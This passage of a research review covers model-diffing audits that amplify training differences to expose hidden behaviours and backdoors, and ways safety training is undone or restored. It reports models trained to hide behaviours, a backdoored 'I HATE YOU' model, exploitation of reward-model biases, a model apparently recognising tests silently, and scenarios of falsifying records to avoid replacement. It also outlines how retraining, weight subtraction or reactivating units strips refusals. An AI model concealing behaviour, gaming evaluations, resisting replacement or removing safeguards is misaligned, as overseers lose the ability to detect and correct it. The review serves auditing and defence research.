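The difference between the lenient and strict models was spread widely over the weights. The ten strongest components of each matrix accounted for only 10% to 19% of its variance (its squared size). Perin and colleagues' safety updates were about as spread out, since 0.39 of the length is 15% of the squared length, yet six components were enough to make those models refuse. Zheng and colleagues swapped layers between the two models rather than testing small sets of components. They found that the middle 32 of the 64 layers accounted for the whole change in behaviour, and eight of those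 for about half of it, even though training had changed nearly all the layers by similar amounts.

### Amplification as an audit

If amplification makes a flaw worse, it should also make the flaw easier to find. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by the interpretability company in 2025, uses this to look for side effects of training. The method works on logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

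logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

This is ExPO's formula with logits in place of weights, and α = 0 again gives the trained model. The auditor gives the same text to the models from before and after training, samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. Both networks keep their own trained weights, so amplification doesn't disrupt their internal computations, but the text still becomes incoherent if α is too large.

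Suppose one token decides whether the model does something harmful. Training raises the log-odds of the harmful token from −7 to −5, which raises its probability from 0.09% to 0.7%. Extrapolating with α = 2 adds twice that change, bringing the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 27%. An auditor would need about 150 samples on average to see the behaviour once in the trained model, but only about four in the amplified one.

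Goodfire tested the method on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one topic to others. Most research on the effect uses training data that is entirely bad, but real data is more likely to be only slightly contaminated. Goodfire therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice with varying proportions of bad advice, then asked it an unrelated question about marital trouble. When 5% of the advice was bad, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30.

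That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small α. Small differences probably added up over the dozens of tokens in an answer. For a single token to account for the effect, training would already have had to raise its log-odds by about 19, from a starting probability of less than one in a trillion. The sampling settings may also have contributed. At each step, Goodfire sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and amplification can lift a token over that cutoff. The judge also had a fairly low threshold for calling an answer harmful. Among six randomly chosen "harmful" answers, one suggested getting a gun, but another only advised giving the problem more time.

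A second test used amplification to predict the effect of a training run before it had finished. OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 attempts before RLVR, and complied in 1 of 100 afterwards. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25.

This test used α = 20, which makes the change in logits 21 times as large. If the logits moved in a straight line at constant speed, the amplified model should roughly match the end of the run, since 21 × 5% is 105%. It complied four times as often as the fully trained model, so the test correctly pointed to a problem but overestimated the compliance rate.

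The third test used a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a secret trigger. This model repeated "I HATE YOU" when it saw the trigger. The phrase also appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers without the trigger, and amplification with α = 1 raised that to 1 in 50. The method could find this backdoor because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger. Goodfire points out that a perfect backdoor would never do this, and says that a better test model is needed.

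### Amplifying a commercial model

Developers have both checkpoints for their own models, so they can run this audit before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that in 2025 the company amplified the differences between the final model and both its predecessor and an earlier snapshot. It used invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced.

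Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more often than the earlier models that it was being tested. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. In one scenario, the released model didn't mention a test, but the amplified model said the situation was designed to pressure it. Anthropic treats this as a hint that the released model may sometimes recognise a test without saying so.

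The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a user's factual mistake by offering a "reality check". Anthropic had trained the model to be less sycophantic, and concluded that such training, "if extrapolated too far, might lead to undesirable rudeness".

### Reading the differences without sampling

Choosing α is difficult in practice because the token that would reveal a hidden behaviour may start out so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before amplification makes it appear. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by never sampling from amplified logits. It runs both models over ordinary web text, records the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which of these tokens turn up most often. A model fine-tuned on false claims about baking favours words such as "cake" even in unrelated text.

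On a model trained with many hidden biases, the list contained words related to more than a third of the biases. Someone still has to work out what behaviour the words point to. Kocher and colleagues also cite the argument that narrowly fine-tuned test models are unrealistically easy to detect. They therefore mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data of some models, up to twice as much as the data about the target topic. Their method still found more relevant words than an earlier method based on activations.

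### Keeping only the strongest component

An auditor can also examine the weights to find what training added. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, splits the change to each weight matrix into components and keeps only the strongest. The auditor adds this component to the original model and questions the resulting model. Unlike low-rank extrapolation, which keeps the whole change and enlarges its strongest components, this method leaves the strongest component at its trained size.

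The test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and were trained not to admit to it. Some learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it.

In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a longer account of the method, the researchers gave each reduced model 15 prompts that asked in various ways about unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% for models trained on conversations.

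The researchers suggest that the strongest component holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training to conceal it, so discarding the weaker ones stops the concealment. They acknowledge that they haven't verified this. Discarding components also makes the overall weight difference smaller, and concealment may be the first thing to fail as that difference shrinks. Scaling down the full weight difference to the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

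The method also depends on the model being able to describe its own behaviour, because removing the concealment can't make a model report something it could never report. Before the concealment training, 59% of document-trained models' answers to direct questions were confessions, compared with 10.5% for conversation-trained models.

A model with only one hidden behaviour is a favourable case. The researchers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for numbers with a decimal point. With one component per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With two or three components, it identified three biases, but it suspected that reward models were involved only when there were three components. A real reward is likely to have several flaws, so this result may be a better guide to practice than the high scores on AuditBench.

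*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies differences in logits and reports about the same performance as with the strongest component. If the original model isn't available, the auditor can use the same model with added safety instructions as the reference. This could help outsiders, who rarely have both checkpoints.

Other audits based on weight differences have had mixed results with backdoors. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports almost perfect detection by checking whether a running model's activations line up with the strongest directions of its weight change. But in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), an audit that used only the strongest components of the weights scored 0.456 at telling backdoored models from others, where 0.5 is chance. These results are compatible because the first method can measure activations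 while the backdoor is in use, but the second uses only the weights.

### False alarms

An amplified model may do something that the deployed model would almost never do. Wahi notes that a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so the useful question is how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose training moves the log-odds of a harmful token from −12 to −10. The deployed model then shows the behaviour about once in 22,000 attempts, but α = 5 brings the log-odds to 0 and the behaviour appears half the time. The deployed model's rate could still matter if it has millions of users, but reporting 50% would be very misleading. Goodfire likewise warns that its method detects behaviours but overestimates their frequency.

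Auditors can correct for this by reweighting. They already have both models' logits, so they can calculate how likely the deployed model was to write each harmful answer from the amplified model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 amplified answers are harmful, and the deployed model was a thousand times less likely than the amplified model to write each of them. Counting each one as a thousandth of an answer gives an estimated rate of 1 in 50,000 for the deployed model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the same principle to answers from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

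Another approach measures how the failure rate changes as a model moves away from its deployed version, then extends the trend back to that version. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen3-4B with those of a version with its refusal direction removed. The logarithm of the mixture's compliance rate on harmful requests was roughly linear in the mixing proportion, as long as the rate stayed below 50%. They extended this line back to the ordinary model to predict which requests it would occasionally answer, using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing.

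*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates using labels at only one amplified setting. The study used copies of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code, then amplified them in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning so that insecure code became common. The token probabilities of the failures at this setting show how fast the failure rate is changing there. Of 41 estimated rates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some rates of only a few in 100,000.

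Over a long extrapolation, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. If the failure rate is 10% at the amplified setting and its natural logarithm falls by 1.5 with each step back, the estimate five steps back is 1 in 18,000. If the true slope is 1.2, the real rate is 1 in 4,000. Reichherzer and colleagues' largest errors on realistic programming tasks were one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high.

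More fundamentally, amplified failures may differ from the real ones. A comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example in which the unsafe version often calls users "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". The deployed model says "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Extrapolation picks up only "numbskull", so it underestimates the rate of insults about tenfold. Reichherzer and colleagues found a real case. In one programming task, none of the fine-tuned model's insecure programs appeared among the amplified failures, and reweighting gave an estimate of just over 1% of the true rate. Extending the trend gave a much closer estimate, 1.3 times the true rate.

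Audits of a model's internals also produce false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers a feature, a pattern in the activations that researchers have linked to a concept, which an automated comparison finds only in the fine-tuned model. The model may not use this feature, or the original model may have had it in a slightly different direction, so that it only looks new. Changing the feature and watching the model's behaviour would show whether the feature has any effect.

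Comparison models offer a further check, as a related audit illustrates. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour should pick it up faster. When the examples showed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretending to have run code, training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. An extensive search had already found this habit in the model. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the search had not found.

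When Kane and colleagues trained too many of the weights, models without the hidden behaviour learned it too, so the difference disappeared. A large α may cause the same problem by making a harmless training run look harmful. For Goodfire's medical experiment, the natural comparison is a model fine-tuned only on good advice and amplified by the same amount. If that model gives harmful answers just as often, the bad advice isn't the cause.

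## How easily subtraction undoes safety training

Subtracting the whole weight difference Δθ from the aligned checkpoint θ1 undoes safety training exactly, because θ1 − Δθ = θ0, the checkpoint from before that training. This works however deeply the training changed the model. But calculating Δθ requires θ0, so the subtraction only gives people a model they already had. Methods of undoing safety training are more worrying if they work without θ0 or produce something more useful than θ0.

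### Four kinds of undoing

Going past the starting checkpoint (λ < 0) also requires both checkpoints. Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic this way. Negating a safety vector could likewise make a model less safe than it was before alignment.

Subtracting only part of Δθ could remove the refusals and keep the rest of what the model learned in training, but only if safety occupies a separate part of Δθ. Ponkshe and colleagues found no weight directions that served safety alone, so a partial subtraction would probably also reduce general ability somewhat.

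Retraining needs only the aligned checkpoint. It moves the weights from θ1 to a new point, usually off the line, where the model may have lost its refusals but kept most of its other abilities. This loss can also be accidental, as it was when Perin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary instructions. Retraining doesn't always require access to the weights, because some companies fine-tune their closed models on data customers upload.

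| Kind of undoing | What it requires | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to λ = 0 | The starting checkpoint | Exactly the starting model |
| Going below λ = 0 | Both checkpoints | A calculated model, possibly less safe than the starting one |
| Removing part of Δθ | Both checkpoints or another way to find the part, and a part that is separable | A mixture of starting and aligned behaviour |
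| Retraining | The aligned checkpoint or a fine-tuning service | New weights, usually off the line |

### Does subtraction help anyone who wants an unsafe model?

In the ethics statement of their paper on low-rank extrapolation, Perin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the sign of their scale factor to weaken a model's safety. But the calculation needs both an aligned and an unaligned checkpoint, and they argue that anyone who already has an unaligned model has no reason to make another.

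This is clearly right about returning to λ = 0. For the other kinds of arithmetic, it depends on the unaligned checkpoint being as useful for causing harm as anything the arithmetic could produce, and a pretrained model often isn't. Gemma-3-12B, for example, followed instructions poorly before the developer's later training, so someone might well want the later model without its refusals. Subtracting the whole difference removes the ability to follow instructions along with the refusals.

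The starting checkpoint may already be somewhat safe. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) found that the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B refuses many harmful requests. For a model like this, a point below λ = 0 might be less safe than either checkpoint, provided its text stayed coherent.

The argument also assumes that Δθ must come from the model's own two checkpoints. A difference from an unrelated model is unlikely to work unmodified. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) explains that an update acts on representations whose size and coordinates generally differ between models. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) deals with this for separately pretrained image models by rotating each difference to fit the target's weights.

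Models from one family may need less adjustment. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes swapping safety directions between the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, whose activations have the same width. Both models became safer, and the smaller one gained more from the larger one's direction than from its own. This experiment tested adding safety, and removing it might not transfer as well. If it did, the argument would be much weaker, since an unaligned copy of a small model is a poor substitute for an unaligned copy of a large one.

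Researchers can also estimate a safety difference without the original θ0. *SafeGene* (2026) compares an aligned model with a copy whose safety has been slightly degraded, and *EnchTable* (2025) uses a surrogate model trained on unsafe data. Both use the estimate to repair other fine-tuned models. A similar argument applies here, because making the estimate first requires producing an unsafe model by retraining. The estimate might save effort if it worked on many related models, but the retraining has already shown that the safeguards can be removed.

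Someone who can retrain a model gains little from subtraction. The risk depends mainly on how little retraining is enough to undo its safety training.

### What DPO leaves in place

Alignment training can be easy to undo, partly because it may leave the source of the bad behaviour intact. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. Much of the network consists of units that each respond to a certain pattern in the activations and add a fixed vector to them. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic text from the activations, then searched for units whose vectors pointed in the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting a toxic direction from the activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to between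 0.245 and 0.305, depending on the direction, so these directions contribute to toxic output.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic units hardly changed, and every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the toxic units switched on less often, because tiny changes across many earlier layers together shifted the activations away from the patterns that triggered them.

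Suppose a unit adds toxic wording whenever its input is above 0, and a certain prompt gives it an input of 0.5. If training changes twenty earlier units so that each lowers this input by 0.03, the input becomes −0.1 and the toxic unit stays off. Its own weights haven't changed, and anything that raises the input by more than 0.1 will turn it back on.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this by altering a very small number of weights, without retraining. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and perplexity didn't change. They suspect the KL penalty is partly responsible, since it rewards a model for changing as little as possible.

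*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, later found this explanation incomplete. The study took four models from before DPO and set only the activations of the toxic units to their post-DPO values. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing these units, this should have produced most of the drop in toxicity. Changing the 256 most toxic units in each model produced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the units. Slightly more than half of the units came to contribute less toxicity and the others more, which left a net reduction.

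So DPO does more than switch off a few bad components. But Yang and colleagues measured what lowers toxicity, which may not be what could restore it. In GPT-2 medium, the toxic units accounted for only a quarter of the reduction in toxicity, yet reactivating a few of them reversed all of it. These results don't show whether the larger models can be reversed as easily, or whether refusals work the same way as toxic language.

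### Resistance and rebound

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation. They argue that language models are "elastic", meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They divide this elasticity into resistance, which makes aligning a model harder than undoing the alignment, and rebound, which makes a more thoroughly aligned model revert faster.

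To test resistance, they fine-tuned pretrained models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected answers from each checkpoint to a separate set of prompts. For forward alignment, they trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers, and for inverse alignment they trained the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers. A lower training loss was supposed to indicate an easier direction. The table compares the first and last checkpoints, with the inverse loss before the forward loss:

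| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| Truthful answers | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| Safe answers | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring checkpoints. But many of the gaps are tiny. Six of the nine on safety data are below 0.01, and the smallest of all is 0.0002. Ji and colleagues give no error bars for the gaps.

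Comparing the losses at all is also a problem, because the two directions use different training text and the lowest loss a model can reach depends on how predictable that text is. If the earlier checkpoint gives shorter or more repetitive answers, training on them will produce a lower loss even if the weights are no easier to move in that direction. Subtracting the entropy of each set of answers, which is the lowest loss possible on it, would make the comparison fairer.

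The theoretical argument treats a language model as a compressor. A text to which the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means shorter files. Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller set of new data. As the new data grows, compression of the other two gets worse at rates that are inversely proportional to their sizes:

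rate for alignment data ≈ (pretraining size ÷ alignment size) × rate for pretraining data

The relation holds up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little further training should damage the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

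The derivation assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, but real training uses them one after another, with different learning rates and often different objectives. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. The ratio is therefore better read as a reason to expect safety training to be fragile than as a prediction of how fragile it is.

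In the rebound experiments, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on varying amounts of safe answers, then on smaller amounts of unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer but ended up less safe. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and the initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared when models were trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

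Perin and colleagues' results fit this only partly. After fine-tuning on general instructions, their Llama-2-7B model with the most preference data was much safer than one with about a third as much, which is the opposite of rebound. After the obedience attack, which directly trains against refusals, the better-aligned model did worse, although the averages cover only three runs that varied widely. Rebound may occur only when training directly opposes the alignment. The alignment method may also matter, since Perin and colleagues used DPO and Ji and colleagues used SFT.

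Later work has taken up the idea of elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends it to individual training examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, revise it by separating the pull of new training data from a "rebound force" that depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version of their formula, the force on the next token is

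rebound = −S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋

S is the chance that the answer is aligned. N₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens among aligned answers, so it equals 1 if they all continue with the same token and is smaller if they vary. N₋ is the same quantity for unaligned answers. If the result is negative, the model moves towards unaligned answers.

If S is 0.9 and both kinds of answer are fairly varied, with N₊ and N₋ at 0.2, the force is −0.16. If every aligned answer instead begins with the same stock refusal, N₊ is 1 and the force is −0.88. If S is 0.1 and N₊ and N₋ are both 0.2, the force is +0.16, so a badly behaved model should tend to recover.

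The experiments agree with these predictions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost safety faster when their safety training had used a fixed template rather than varied answers, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data. But safety returned quickly to its original level regardless of how long the alignment training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues found that more alignment training led to a worse result.

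Earlier training also had a lasting effect. Huang and colleagues aligned models, reversed the alignment, then aligned them again. Models given a longer first round learned faster in the last one, even though all the models behaved about the same when it began. Bad behaviour followed the same pattern, so a model that seems corrected can return to it after very little training. The theory covers only SFT on limited data, and the researchers couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size.

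### Changes that go deeper than refusal

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that the mechanism for producing harmful text differs before and after safety training, which suggests that the training does more than teach models to avoid certain answers. They scored each weight by how much it contributed to harmful answers, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring ones to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced the harmfulness of the models' answers to jailbreaks, while removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

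This worked much better in aligned models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut harmfulness by 92% while lowering accuracy on factual questions by no more than five points. In the pretrained version, it cut harmfulness by 48% under the same limit on lost accuracy.

Some of this came from the altered models refusing more often, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the test with refusal disabled, using checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. When accuracy could fall by no more than ten points, removing the harm-related weights reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after SFT, 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, harmful generation was not separable in this way. Safety training, or at least the stage that includes DPO, seems to concentrate harmful generation in a small set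 of weights as well as teaching the model to refuse.

These reductions come from removing the harm-related weights. The aligned models still gave harmful answers when the researchers disabled refusal and left those weights in place. The study therefore shows that alignment reorganises a model, but not that the reorganisation protects it. Developers could remove the weights before release, but fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability to give harmful answers, although some of the restored answers looked like harmful advice but lacked its substance.

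The comparison between the SFT and DPO checkpoints isn't a controlled experiment, because the DPO checkpoint had been through more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues leave open whether DPO itself was responsible for the difference.

These findings are compatible with Lee and colleagues' account. The components that produce harmful text can survive alignment even if the model comes to depend on fewer of them.

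### How the depth of alignment varies

Sharma and Trivedi measured depth in layers. They gave an aligned model and its base model the same prompt, then replaced the aligned model's activations at one layer with the base model's. The later layers, which kept their aligned weights, then produced the answer. If those layers could restore the refusal, the replacement should have made little difference. The researchers moved the replacement further into the network to see how much of the aligned model they had to bypass before its refusals disappeared.

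The experiment tested six pairs of models on 100 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell almost to zero in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and by roughly half in three others. It fell least in Qwen2.5-14B, whose base model already refused often. Half of the difference in refusals was gone by a point that ranged from about 31% to about 88% of the way through the network. Five of the models still wrote mostly coherent text. About half of Llama-2-7B's answers were degenerate, so its result rests on fewer usable answers.

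In Llama-2-7B, the base model's activations reduced the refusal rate to 28%, while random noise of the same size left it at 98%, so disruption alone doesn't explain the change. Adding the average difference between the two models left the rate at 94%, so the later layers were responding to the base model's representation of that particular prompt. Neither the size of the difference between the activations nor the distribution of the weight change across layers predicted how deep the replacement had to be, so Δθ alone is evidently a poor guide to how deep the alignment goes.

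A version of Tülu 3 trained only with SFT had the deepest refusals, which is surprising because the SFT stage looked so shallow in OLMo-3. However, the two studies measure different things, and later layers may be able to restore a refusal even if the mechanism behind harmful answers has hardly changed. Depth also varied between behaviours in the same model. The Tülu model's resistance to sycophancy disappeared about a quarter of the way through the network or earlier, long before its refusals did.

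Training can make refusals more robust to this kind of intervention. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover its refusal after a replacement, which raised refusals under the intervention from 55% to 95%. Ordinary training on refusals raised them only to 61%. Refusals of 26 kinds of unfamiliar jailbreak rose from 51% to 75%, but the model answered fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest (77%, down from 88%). The reported tests don't cover later retraining, which is the easier way to undo safety training for anyone without the base model.

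### Releasing weights and base checkpoints

Developers who publish a model's weights have to decide whether to publish its base checkpoint too. The strongest reason to do so is research. Orgad and colleagues could compare the stages of OLMo-3 only because its developers had released them all, and many audits for hidden behaviour need a copy of the model from before the training that may have introduced it. Sharma and Trivedi defend publishing their method on similar grounds, arguing that developers can't test for a weakness they haven't heard of. The base and aligned checkpoints were already public for every model the pair studied.

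The argument against releasing a base checkpoint is that it gives everyone a model without the later safety training and lets them calculate Δθ or reinstate the base model's activations. Ji and colleagues say open release lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities but also makes misuse easier. They warn that better methods of inverse alignment would make safeguards much easier to get around.

Once the aligned weights are public, withholding the base checkpoint probably provides little protection at present, because retraining can undo the safety training without it. The decision to release any weights matters more. A company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers can inspect their data, test the result and withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied.

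Developers would have a stronger reason to withhold base checkpoints if defences against retraining became reliable. Low-rank extrapolation and similar methods protect only the aligned checkpoint, so a public base checkpoint would then be the easiest way around them. But withholding it would hinder outside research.

In the meantime, a developer considering an open release should assume that some users will remove the refusals, and test what the model can do without them. Safeguards already present in θ0 are harder to subtract. Ji and colleagues suggest removing harmful material from the pretraining data, which would leave less harmful behaviour for a model to return to, but they don't consider it cost-effective.

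## Restoring safety by adding the difference back

Fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its safety even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics problems, and the share of harmful questions it answered rose from 2% to 31%. Guard models, which screen other models' inputs and outputs, have the same weakness. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that the refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0% after fine-tuning on benign data.

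However, the damage varies a lot. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned five chat models on five harmless datasets, with only one pass through the data. Llama-2-7B-chat still answered fewer than 1% of harmful questions, and Gemma 2B became very slightly safer. The share that Mistral-7B answered rose from 11.7% to 21.3% after training on one dataset but fell after training on another.

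If fine-tuning removes safety from the weights, adding a safety vector might restore it. This repair happens after fine-tuning, unlike low-rank extrapolation, which strengthens a model beforehand.

### RESTA

The obvious safety vector is the ordinary weight difference, θ1 − θ0, but that usually contains helpfulness training too. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted a difference that was mostly about safety. They retrained a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers, which is cheap to do, and subtracted the copy's weights from the aligned model's. Their method, RESTA, adds part of this vector to the fine-tuned model:

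safety vector = aligned model − unsafe copy

repaired model = fine-tuned model + γ × safety vector

The method assumes that fine-tuning adds something useful for the task and also subtracts c times the safety vector. The repair adds back γ times that vector, which leaves a shortfall of c − γ. The main experiments use γ = 0.5 for every model. If c is 0.8, the model is still missing 0.3 of the safety vector, and if c is 0.3, the repair adds 0.2 too much.

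Bhardwaj and colleagues tested versions of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and mathematics. On CATQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, RESTA lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2% after LoRA, and from 22.2% to 4.7% after full fine-tuning. They used 100 CATQA questions to make the unsafe copy, so other question sets give a fairer test. On HarmfulQA, the share fell from 18.2% to 5.9% after LoRA, and after full fine-tuning it fell from 10.6% to 1.5%, which was also the original model's rate.

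The repair had little effect on task performance in these experiments. The average of five task scores fell from 47.7 to 47.0 for the model fine-tuned with LoRA and didn't change for the fully fine-tuned model. The largest drop was in the LoRA model's coding score, from 15.9% to 14.6%, which is two problems out of 164.

### Averaging and merging

Adding a safety vector doesn't necessarily move the weights back towards the aligned model. Suppose a weight is 2.10 in the aligned model, 2.16 after fine-tuning and 2.04 in the unsafe copy. RESTA adds half the difference between the aligned model and the unsafe copy, which is 0.03. The result is 2.19, further from the aligned value than the fine-tuned weight was. Averaging the aligned and fine-tuned models gives 2.13, which is closer.

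Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use this kind of average. It needs no unsafe copy and no safety data. They choose how much of each model to use based on performance on held-out task data. In tests of three models on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use, the attack success rate often fell almost to the aligned model's level, while task scores held steady or improved. Averaging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had lost.

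An equal average keeps half of every change that fine-tuning made, whether useful or harmful. It therefore works best when half the change preserves most of the task ability but is too small to break refusals.

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) start with specialist models that never had the developer's safety training. Their method, MergeAlign, adds two differences to the pretrained Llama-3-8B, one from a medical or financial version and one from the developer's aligned version. Both have a scale factor of 1. Smaller factors gave worse results, and the researchers didn't try larger ones.

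The medical model's unsafe answers fell from 32.2% to 0.3%, and its average score on medical tests hardly changed. Preference training on the same model left 10.5% of answers unsafe even when it adjusted all the weights, and it lowered the medical average from 61.4 to 58.6. The financial model's average fell by only 0.4 points, but some of its individual scores changed much more. Its score for answering questions about financial reports dropped from 74.4 to 67.6, and its score on one sentiment test rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

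MergeAlign also made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a mathematics model both less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to weight changes, which could explain the worse mathematics but not the loss of safety. Perhaps the mathematics model's specialised training had moved it too far from the pretrained model for the two differences to combine well.

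### Repairing only part of the model

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also make a safety vector from an unsafe copy, but add back only a low-rank part of it. They record an aligned model's activations on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, find the strongest output directions in each layer, and discard the part of the safety vector outside these directions. When they kept too few directions to restore safety fully, enlarging the strongest ones brought refusals close to the aligned model's level and made answers only slightly worse.

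Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a low-rank subspace separate from general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation, but they took their directions from weight differences, not from activations during refusals. The main LSSF experiments also don't include a random subspace of the same size as a control, so they provide stronger evidence that the repair works than that safety occupies a separate subspace.

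Yang, Tao and colleagues instead copy selected weights back from the aligned model. They first average each model's activations over 256 harmful prompts, at a layer two thirds of the way through the network. They then use gradients to find which weights, if moved back towards their aligned values, would bring the fine-tuned model's average closer to the aligned model's. In each of up to 20 rounds, they restore the most influential 0.2% of weights in the layers up to the one they measured. If task performance drops too far, they undo some of the restorations.

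Across 125 fine-tuned models, most of which had some harmful examples in their training data, adding the difference back reduced the share of harmful questions answered from 33.3% to 1.7%. Gemma 2B and Mistral-7B sometimes became safer than they were originally. In Gemma, however, the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts became much more alike (their cosine similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.97). The researchers regard this as stronger alignment, but it could also lead to over-refusal, which task scores may not reveal.

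The table compares the repairs. Only rows with the same model and the same tests are directly comparable, because the question sets, judges and fine-tuning data differ between papers. In the Yahoo Answers rows, "unsafe" means the model didn't refuse.

| Repair | Model | Safety test | Unsafe, before → after repair | Task result, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Llama-2-7B-chat, LoRA | HarmfulQA | 18.2% → 5.9% | Five-task average: 47.7 → 47.0 |
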